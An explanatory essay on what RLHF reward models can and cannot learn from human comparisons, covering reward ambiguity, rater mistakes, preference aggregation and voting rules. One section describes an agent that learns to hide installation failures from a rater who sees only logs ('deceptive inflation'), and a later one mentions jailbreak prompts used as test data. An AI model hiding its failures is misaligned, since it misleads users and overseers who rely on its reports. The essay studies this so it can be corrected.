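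The constant doesn't affect the policy that RLHF trains, because it raises the scores of all replies to a prompt equally and cancels when we rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. But it matters if a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by passing a request to a human expert whenever the best reply scores below 3.

A Bayesian treatment shows this ambiguity but can't remove it. If the rewards of two replies have independent standard normal priors, the average of the two rewards has a standard deviation of 0.71. After a million comparisons of the replies, we would know the gap between their rewards almost exactly, but the standard deviation of the average would still be 0.71. An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score, which hides this uncertainty.

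A free constant does more harm when a task can take a varying number of steps. A robot that loses 1 point per step on the way to a goal gets −5 for a five-step route and −10 for a ten-step one, so it prefers the shorter route. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the totals become 5 and 10, and the robot does best by never arriving. Two clips of equal length would gain the same amount, so comparisons between them fit both rewards equally well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) report in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the standard method did catastrophically badly on tasks like this until they added a stopgap fix.

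### Which ambiguities matter?

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. If all of these rewards lead to the same best policies, the ambiguity doesn't matter to anyone who only wants a best policy.

| Unlimited data | What stays unknown | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
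|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for impossible events | Yes |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Bradley-Terry errors | Potential-based shaping; rewards for events the agent can't reach | Yes |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The same, plus the unit of measurement | Yes |
| Comparisons in which people never make errors | How strong the preferences are | Not always |
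| Demonstrations of every best action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best | Yes |

The clips in the first row can differ in length, and one can even be empty, so these comparisons determine the constant for each step. The missing unit in the third row is harmless for a single reward, but it caused the scale problem when we averaged several possible utility functions.

People who make errors can reveal more than people who don't. In a scaled-down version of an example from Knox and colleagues, a risky action wins *w* or loses 1, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 0. The risky action is better on average if *w* is 1.1 and worse if *w* is 0.9. Someone who never errs always prefers the win to the safe result, and the safe result to the loss, so their comparisons of these outcomes are the same in both cases. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose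 the win over the safe result 75 per cent of the time if *w* is 1.1 and 71 per cent if it is 0.9, so several hundred answers would distinguish the two. Skalse and colleagues emphasise that this works only if people's errors follow the model exactly.

Ambiguity about a reward can be harmless in one environment and dangerous in another. Suppose a robot watches an expert cross an icy bridge, where one crossing in ten ends in the river. Reaching the far bank might be worth 2 and falling in −8, or reaching the bank might be worth 0 and falling in 10. Crossing is worth 1 on average in both cases, so the expert behaves the same way. If the ice gets worse and half of all crossings end in the river, crossing is worth −3 under the first reward and 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards that depend on where an action leads, demonstrations may place no limit on the action's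 average reward wherever the probabilities of its outcomes change.

A robot with a posterior would leave the odds of the two rewards unchanged. It could then ask a person to compare a crossing that reached the bank with one that ended in the river, and the answer would show which reward is right.

### Separating goals from mistakes

These results assume that we know how a person's reward leads to their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what we can learn without knowing this. They describe a person as a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy:

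p(R) = π

The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. Even if we know the policy perfectly, and can predict what the person would do in any situation, very different pairs of planner and reward fit it:

- **A perfectly rational person.** The reward gives 1 point for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- **A perfectly irrational person.** The reward subtracts 1 point for whatever the person does, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
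- **A person who wants nothing.** All rewards are zero, and the planner produces the behaviour out of habit.

In fact, for any reward whatsoever, some planner produces the observed behaviour. More observations can't help, because we already know the whole policy.

Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do, doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the three pairs above contain little else, so they are among the simplest. Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't rule out that people want the opposite of what we think.

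A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

We can reproduce the problem in the Bradley-Terry model by multiplying the reward gap by a reliability β that may be negative. The person picks A 88 per cent of the time if A is better by 2 and β is 1, but also if B is better by 2 and β is −1, which means they tend to choose the worse option. If we begin 99 per cent sure that β is positive, then after a million answers we will be 99 per cent sure that A is better. We favour A only because we assumed that people tend to choose what they prefer, and their answers can't test that assumption.

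That assumption seems reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few such assumptions, which they call normative, will be enough to infer the rest from data. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and that these judgments often agree, so people must share some normative assumptions.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Owain Evans and colleagues inferred preferences, false beliefs and biases together from movements in a simple grid world. Someone who takes a long way round to avoid a bakery may dislike cake, wrongly think the shop is closed, or love cake and be trying to resist it. A few actions often weren't enough to identify one set of preferences, but the posterior captured the range of explanations that human observers gave. *Human irrationality* (2021) adds that a correctly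 modelled bias can provide extra information about the reward, while wrongly assuming that people are rational can leave a robot worse off than keeping its prior.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that anyone who knew both a person's behaviour and their irrationality could deduce their preferences. This doesn't always hold, because a person who acts purely from habit would do the same things whatever they wanted.

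Modest assumptions are enough to rule out absurd explanations of people's behavior but may not settle real disputes. A smoker who says he wants to quit but buys cigarettes every morning may enjoy smoking and say what people expect to hear, or he may want to stop and keep failing. Both explanations fit the assumption that people usually choose what they prefer. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about Allais's gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

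A Bayesian system can make this problem visible by assigning probabilities to several planners and showing how its conclusions depend on them. If it assumes a single planner, as Ramachandran and Amir's method does, readers can't tell from a precise posterior how much of the result came from that assumption.

### More data, more confidence, wrong answer

Suppose people compare a polished answer that contains an error with a plain answer that is correct. Raters notice the error 40 per cent of the time and then choose the correct answer. Otherwise they choose the polished one, which therefore wins 60 per cent of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward gap of

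log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

in favour of the wrong answer. After 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.20, and a system with a flat prior would be about 98 per cent sure that the wrong answer was better. After 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.065, and the system would see less than one chance in a billion that it was mistaken. The value of another comparison would be almost zero, so the system would stop asking.

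Bayes' rule does not expose this mistake, because the posterior measures only the uncertainty that remains if the response model is correct. We could add a second hypothesis, that the correct answer is better and raters miss the error in the other answer 60 per cent of the time. Both hypotheses predict the same results, so further comparisons would never change their relative odds. But the posterior would at least reflect this uncertainty, and the system could look for a different kind of evidence, such as the choices of raters who have been shown the error.

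If raters noticed the error 60 per cent of the time, the gap would correctly favour the right answer, but it would be only 0.405 however serious the error was.

### Do people judge total reward or regret?

The standard model of how people compare clips of behaviour, which Christiano and colleagues used, adds up the rewards in each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where the clip starts and ends. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before any crash, and another shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

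Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. (This differs from minimax regret, which concerns uncertainty about utilities.) When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − [total reward in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the long-run value of a state if the agent acts optimally from there. Take the robot that loses 1 point per step, and place it five steps from its goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A clip of two steps away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. If we put regret into the logistic formula instead, 98 per cent of people should prefer the clip that approaches the goal.

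Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned the scoring and then compared short clips. After excluding people who hadn't understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average prediction loss, where lower is better, was 0.57 for a model based on regret, 0.62 for one based on total reward, and 0.69 for guessing.

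These figures are unimpressive for a single answer, but over 1,812 answers the evidence favours regret over total reward by more than 10³⁰ to 1, if we treat the answers as independent. A Bayesian system could therefore learn which response model was better if it included both. The comparison was easy in this experiment because the researchers had taught the participants the true reward. In RLHF nobody knows the true reward, so a different reward can sometimes make up for a wrong response model.

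Using the wrong model also mattered less as the data grew. With 181 or more comparisons, both models always led to nearly optimal policies, while with 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model. Without those comparisons, the total-reward model produced policies worse than moving at random.

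*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the system interprets their answers as judgments about reward. The fitted "reward" for each action is then the negative of its regret. An agent that always picks the action with the highest value will still act optimally, because the best action has zero regret. But the values depend on what was best in the training environment, so they may mislead an agent in a different one.

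One remedy is to compare complete trajectories that start from the same point. The two models then agree if actions have predictable results, because there are no later events left to judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole trajectories when they repaired written rewards, partly to reduce this kind of error. The models also mostly agree when a language model gives a single reply.

Another remedy is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed one group of about 40 people each clip's total reward and another group its regret. They didn't tell either group to use the numbers, but each group's answers moved towards the number it saw. Training people to judge clips by total reward or by regret also worked in the same task. Only the training in total reward carried over to a different task,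 perhaps because calculating regret had tired people out. Changing the wording of the question had less consistent effects.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A person who rates an AI agent may see its final report but not everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who forms a belief about what happened and judges each result by its expected reward under that belief. RLHF then learns how good the agent's behaviour looks to the rater, which may differ from how good it is.

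In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4 and doing nothing is worth 0. A failure is worth −2 if the error message is visible and −3 if the agent has hidden it, because the user then doesn't know about the failure. If the installation works half the time, attempting it is worth 1 on average when the agent leaves errors visible and 0.5 when it hides them.

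When the agent hides a failure, the rater sees no message and has to guess whether the agent tried at all. If the rater thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, the empty log looks worth 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. Hiding errors therefore looks worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.85, and RLHF rewards it over the honest attempt. The incentive would disappear if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds.

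Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the rater assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and call the practice of looking better than the truth deceptive inflation. They prove that if training on partial observations leads to a worse policy, it must show at least one of the two. For any policy,

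how good it looks = how good it is + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the trained policy looks better to the rater than the best policy but is actually worse, the rater must overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes that each situation always looks the same to the rater and that the system has unlimited comparisons.

A system that knew exactly what raters believed could correct for this, though sometimes only partly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so raters' comparisons can determine only an average of the rewards for those two cases. An enormous reward for success with hidden errors could still fit the data. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four small problems with simulated raters. It found the best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF found it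 in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain in that problem.

When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs provably cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But real raters' beliefs are hard to know and differ from person to person. A posterior that included the belief model would show the remaining ambiguity about the reward, whereas ordinary RLHF treats raters as if they saw everything that happened.

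### Limited attention

Raters can also miss things that are in plain sight. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the Bradley-Terry reward gap with

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + βΔ

where Δ is the reward gap a rater would find after careful thought, β measures how much of it they detect, and η covers habits such as picking the first option. An even split might mean that two replies are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that hardly anybody notices.

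Differences in attention can produce a wrong ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. For example, A, B and C might have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but flaws that are easier to see in some pairs than in others.

| Comparison | Log-odds for the better reply | Share who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A against C | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B against C | 0.5 | 62.2% |

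If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C zero. It ranks B first because B beats C so clearly, although most people correctly prefer A to B.

This kind of error can be detected from the comparisons themselves. If every reply had one score, the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C would equal those for A over C. Here the sum is 0.6, but the log-odds for A over C are 0.1. The error with the polished answer can't be detected this way, because a comparison between only two answers always fits some reward gap.

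Xing looked for this trace in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies. Inconsistencies of this kind made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where each model had a single score. The difference is statistically significant, but the best set of scores loses only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. The result weakens when ties count as half a win for each side, and it could come from mixing different people and prompts rather than from limited attention.

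Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and habit. Whatever rewards we propose, we can find a set of habits that makes them fit the data perfectly. A prior would favour some of these explanations, but we couldn't test that choice with any number of ordinary comparisons. Collecting more labels is also an inefficient way to make up for inattentive raters. If raters are half as sensitive to a small reward gap, we need about four times as many answers to learn which reply is better.

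Response times might help show how far apart two options are. In one experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but the time it took revealed a little. Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, however, and a quick answer to a hard question may only mean that the rater missed the problem.

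### Preferences that take shape in the asking

So far we have assumed that there is a stable preference behind each answer. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments that cast doubt on this. People chose between gambles such as these:

- **The safer bet** has a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- **The long shot** has a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

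People were offered a safer bet and a long shot, both worth about $3.95 on average. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot when asked to value each separately. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding in 1979 but confirmed it instead.

No single utility function can explain both answers, because people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. We could add a response model in which people focus too much on the largest prize when they name a price. Their choices would then show what they want, but we could equally treat the prices as correct and the choices as biased. We can't tell from the answers which is right, for the same reason that we can't separate people's goals from their mistakes by observing their behaviour.

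Medical researchers face a similar problem when they measure the utility of a health condition. *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration* describes the time trade-off, an alternative to the standard gamble in which patients say how many years of life they would give up for perfect health. Someone who expects to live 20 years and would exchange them for 10 in perfect health gives the condition a utility of 0.5. Patients can also mark a point on a line between the worst imaginable health and perfect health. *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma* notes that researchers often don't regard these marks as true utilities, because marking the line involves no risk.

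If a patient maximises expected utility and values every year equally, the standard gamble and the time trade-off must give the same number. But the result often depends on the method, so Chajewska and Koller analysed their standard-gamble and scale ratings separately. In *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy*, ratings marked on a line were lower than standard-gamble scores in every scenario, perhaps because people dislike risk and overestimate small probabilities.

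Even within one method, changing a detail can change people's answers. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) had 101 people rate the same three descriptions of osteoarthritis twice, once as if they had 10 years to live and once using their own life expectancy. Their utilities tended to be lower with their own life expectancy. For the time trade-off, one possible reason is that people care less about distant years and give them up more readily, which lowers the utility even if they think arthritis is just as bad.

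The methods sometimes agree, at least on average. In *Disparities between Ophthalmologists and Patients in Estimating Quality of Life*, 109 patients gave similar average utilities in time trade-offs and on a rating scale. Individual patients' answers could still have differed between the two methods, since differences in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

Some of these differences come from measuring different things. A patient's answer to a standard gamble depends partly on their attitude to risk, and their answer to a time trade-off depends partly on their attitude to the future. A Bayesian model could represent both attitudes and combine the answers. But if the patient has never thought about the condition, they may not have a stable value for it that the model could estimate.

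*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some of the labels people give when rating language models are non-attitudes, answers they produce because somebody asked. Non-attitudes don't predict behaviour and aren't consistent over time. The paper accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, so the problem should be worst for contested questions about values. Raters may also answer a different question from the one a developer had in mind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it what they thought it should learn.

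Asking the same people again can reveal some non-attitudes. Suppose 30 per cent of raters choose at random. The rest have fixed views, and 80 per cent of that group favour reply A. A then wins 71 per cent of comparisons, and if everyone is asked twice, 85 per cent will give the same answer both times. If each answer were an independent draw with a 71 per cent chance of favouring A, as in a Bradley-Terry model with one shared reward, only 59 per cent would. A dataset with one answer per person can't distinguish these cases. Repeating a question won't reveal a bias caused by its wording, because the wording will have the same effect each time.

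A standard Bayesian method treats the utility function as fixed and any inconsistency as random error. Its posterior therefore becomes narrower with every answer, even if the questions are creating the preferences it appears to discover. We could let the hidden utility function in Boutilier's POMDP change when the system asks a question. But if the system then chose questions to maximise the person's final utility, it would have an incentive to ask questions that made the person easier to please.

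## Whose preferences are learned, and are preferences the right target?

Chajewska, Koller and Parr's program advised one woman at a time and used other women's utilities only as a prior. Standard RLHF does not tailor the reward to an individual. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, fitted one reward to the judgements of about 40 contractors and used it to train a model for everybody.

Suppose 60 per cent of answers favour reply A over reply B. If one person gave all the answers, that person is inconsistent, and the two replies are probably close in value. If 100 people gave one answer each, 60 may firmly want A and the other 40 may firmly want B. More answers would then measure the split more precisely but not reduce it. It would be more useful to find out which group a user belongs to or, if everyone has to get the same reply, to decide whose preference to override.

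Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same reward gap in both cases. Halpern and colleagues say this assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noise around a shared truth.

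### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose that 60 people prefer A by 1 unit of utility, 40 prefer B by 10 units, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins 60 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.405 higher than B. But if A is chosen over B, the majority gains 60 units in total and the minority loses 400. If we add up utilities, B is better by 340 units, or 3.4 per person.

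*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case of this kind. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but much worse for the few who need the money.

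Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they don't record how strongly each person prefers an option. If the 60 people preferred A by 10 and the 40 preferred B by 1, no one's answer would change, but total utility would favour A by 560. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

People's mistakes carry some information about how strong their preferences are, but too little to solve the problem. If everyone in the first example chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the mild majority would pick B by mistake so often that A would win only 44 per cent of comparisons, and the pooled gap would correctly favour B. But if the majority preferred A by 3 instead of 1, A would win 57 per cent, even though the summed preferences would still favour B by 220. Halpern and colleagues explain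 that the same problem arises with any response curve that isn't a straight line.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that rewards fitted to pooled preferences rank options by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. That may be roughly true of small differences in taste, but it isn't true of Pell Grants, where a few people care far more than the rest about one option.

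### What would justify adding utilities up?

The best-known argument for the sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three conditions. Each person's preferences among lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the group's preferences do too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant:

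W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant

The third condition means that W can depend only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each member the average of their utilities for those outcomes, and it must also give the group the average of its utilities for them. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant preserves averages in every case.

Many people reject the second condition. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine and two patients need it equally. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to the first patient, but with equal weights the sum of their utilities is the same either way. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. Others object that a sum ignores how utility is distributed. In Halpern and colleagues' example, one reply gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums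 are equal, but multiplying the utilities instead favors the first reply, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

Even if we accept all three conditions, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so we could divide the minority's utilities by 10 without changing any of their choices. The totals would then be 60 to 40 in favour of A. To say that the 1 and the 10 were in the same unit, we had to judge how much the replies mattered to different people, and people's comparisons of A with B don't contain that information. Standard gambles don't contain it either, as the example of the two travellers showed.

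The Bradley-Terry model assigns larger reward gaps to people who choose more consistently, but a careful rater with a mild preference can be as consistent as a careless one who cares deeply. The gaps therefore don't provide a common unit for comparing how strongly different people feel. To make that comparison, we could decide that equal consistency means equal strength of feeling, or that the distance from best to worst outcome counts the same for everybody. These are ethical assumptions that preference data can't test.

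### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that when people disagree, pooled training ranks replies by a voting score called the Borda count. Here, a reply's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other replies.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best-fitting rewards, the slope of the loss is zero for every reply *y*, which means that

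average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = average over z of the share of people who prefer y to z

where *z* runs over all the replies and comparing a reply with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side gives the Borda ranking. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every reply, so ranking by reward gives the same order. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fair sample of pairs and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

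For example, suppose 60 people rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Reply C is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

B comes first, although most people prefer A, and A would have won without the paraphrase. This is a practical problem for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer, because the ranking can depend on how many versions happened to be in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to replies with close neighbours, though someone still has to define "close".

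Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 people claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40 and their favourite would win.

Some developers reduce the answers for each pair to a majority verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests and B wins one, so this seemingly routine data cleaning moves A to first place and changes which group gets its preferred reply.

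Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all five of these requirements: accept any set of individual rankings, always produce a complete and consistent group ranking, rank one option above another when everyone does, rank A against B using only people's rankings of A and B, and prevent any one person from always deciding the result. The paraphrase shows Borda failing the fourth requirement. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which the same set of rankings leads to different results under different voting rules.

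### When the reward overrules everyone

The Borda count at least ranks one reply above another when every rater prefers it. But a real reward model has to score all replies with the same set of weights, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can rank two replies in the opposite order from every rater.

In a version of their example, replies have two features, length and warmth. Two-thirds of raters like both equally. The other third want short replies and don't care about warmth.

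| Reply | Length | Warmth | Utility for the majority | Utility for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.9 |

We train a reward model on comparisons of A, B and C, using a weighted sum of length and warmth. The majority ranks them A, B, C and the minority ranks them C, B, A, so the majority's choice wins two-thirds of the comparisons in every pair. The best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. The replies' lengths are also evenly spaced, so length gets a weight of about 0.47 and warmth gets zero. When we then score D, the reward model ranks it below C because it is shorter, even though both groups prefer D.

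In this example the raters never compared C with D. Ge and colleagues prove that the failure can occur even when the training data contain everyone's ranking of every reply, and with a wide class of convex losses besides the Bradley-Terry one. The same losses fail a second test, pairwise majority consistency. This test requires the reward model to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the majority's preferences on all pairs form a single ranking that the model can express.

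A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a solution. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that unanimity can also fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width of two or more. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in the feature space and the two replies in every comparison differ by the same amount, though majority consistency can still fail.

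Ge and colleagues' remedy builds the ranking from the top. At each position, it places the reply with the best Copeland score that some linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This passes both tests, but it requires every rater's ranking to fit some linear reward. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that requirement by giving each reply its own small correction. A correction can't carry over to a reply that nobody has rated, so they choose the linear part to break as few unanimous and majority preferences as possible by itself. On real deliberation data, the linear part broke 16 per cent fewer of these preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry reward did.

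A 16 per cent reduction is modest. The proofs show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen in large reward models, whose features also change during training. Raters are also seldom unanimous on contested questions. The stronger reason for concern is that if a method can go against a preference every rater shares, we have little assurance about how it treats a minority.

### Keeping the disagreement

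A reward model can instead predict a range of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional models learn either a mean and a variance or a probability for each of several possible scores. The spread represents disagreement, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate, unlike the uncertainty in an ensemble.

They tested this on comparisons that Anthropic had collected, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without giving the model the criterion used for each comparison. They then gave it pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

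| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, judged by average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, judged by bottom 1 per cent of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The bottom two rows come from the same model, so the improvement is due to judging replies by their worst scores. Under this rule, a low score on any one standard, or from any one group of people, comes close to vetoing a reply. This is sensible for bomb-making instructions, but it could rule out every informative answer to a question about religion or politics.

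Another alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't give each reply a single score. It looks for a policy whose replies people prefer at least half the time against those of any rival policy. Suppose three equal groups of people rank replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, so no reply beats both others. The Nash solution gives each reply a third of the time. In the earlier example with the paraphrase, it always gives A, because A beats both B and C.

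In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare the methods by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry model with the same consistency, β. For large β, Nash learning has a distortion of about β/2, the best any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, while RLHF has a distortion of at least about β. When the policy may move only a limited distance from the reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, but the guarantee for Nash learning still holds.

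Even the best guarantee is weak. At β = 5, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound is about 2.5, so for some populations every method gets less than 40 per cent of the achievable average. Using a common scale from 0 to 1 also presupposes an answer to the question that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Nash learning doesn't protect a minority with strong preferences either, and would give everyone A in the example with 60 and 40 people.

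Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, make Nash learning more cautious by accounting for bad outcomes as well as the average win rate. They do this because a reply that half the population loves and half hates can have the same average as one everyone finds acceptable. They report better safety results with no significant drop in the overall win rate.

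### A reward for each person

If the system can give different people different replies, it can give A to the 60 and B to the 40 without comparing their utilities. This is close to the original purpose of preference elicitation. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that place every user's reward in a shared space with a few dimensions, so a handful of comparisons is enough to locate a new user.

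*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* describes a reward model that adapts to a few example comparisons without retraining. For each new pair of replies, the model outputs a probability μ that the first is better and a confidence τ, which together define a Beta distribution. If μ is 0.7, the distribution's standard deviation is 0.14 when τ is 10 and 0.05 when τ is 100.

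Accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 per cent with 64. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2 per cent without any examples, so the gain over that model is in flexibility rather than accuracy. In a test on moral dilemmas, the researchers reversed some of the examples and checked whether the model reversed the same proportion of its verdicts. With 64 examples, the two proportions differed by 7.6 percentage points on average.

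The examples represented a standard such as safety, or a mixture of standards, and the main experiments didn't try to learn what any individual wanted. Another limitation is that the confidence depends on λ, a training setting the developer chooses. If the model could fit each training pair separately, the best τ would be 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples. With λ = 0.1, the best τ for eight examples would be 82, whether they were clear or confusing.

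The model also followed examples that favoured harmful or dishonest replies, with up to 89 per cent accuracy. A developer who personalises a system therefore still has to decide, for all users, which preferences the system should refuse to serve. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

### Is satisfying preferences the goal?

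The main argument for serving people's preferences is that doing so respects their judgement. Adults usually know more about their own lives than a developer does, and a system that overrides them needs some other basis for deciding what is good for them. Preferences are also measurable, so two researchers who disagree about what makes a life good can still agree on which reply a user chose.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against what they call the preferentist approach. They divide it into four claims: that people's behaviour roughly maximises a utility function, that rationality means maximising expected utility, that a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system aligned with many people should satisfy their aggregate preferences.

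Their objection to the first claim goes beyond mistakes and biases. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and some values may not be comparable on a single scale. Someone choosing between a job near ageing parents and a better one abroad may neither prefer one nor regard them as equal. A utility function must score one higher or both the same, because completeness is one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

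Against the second claim, they point out that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so a sadist with consistent preferences meets all four conditions.

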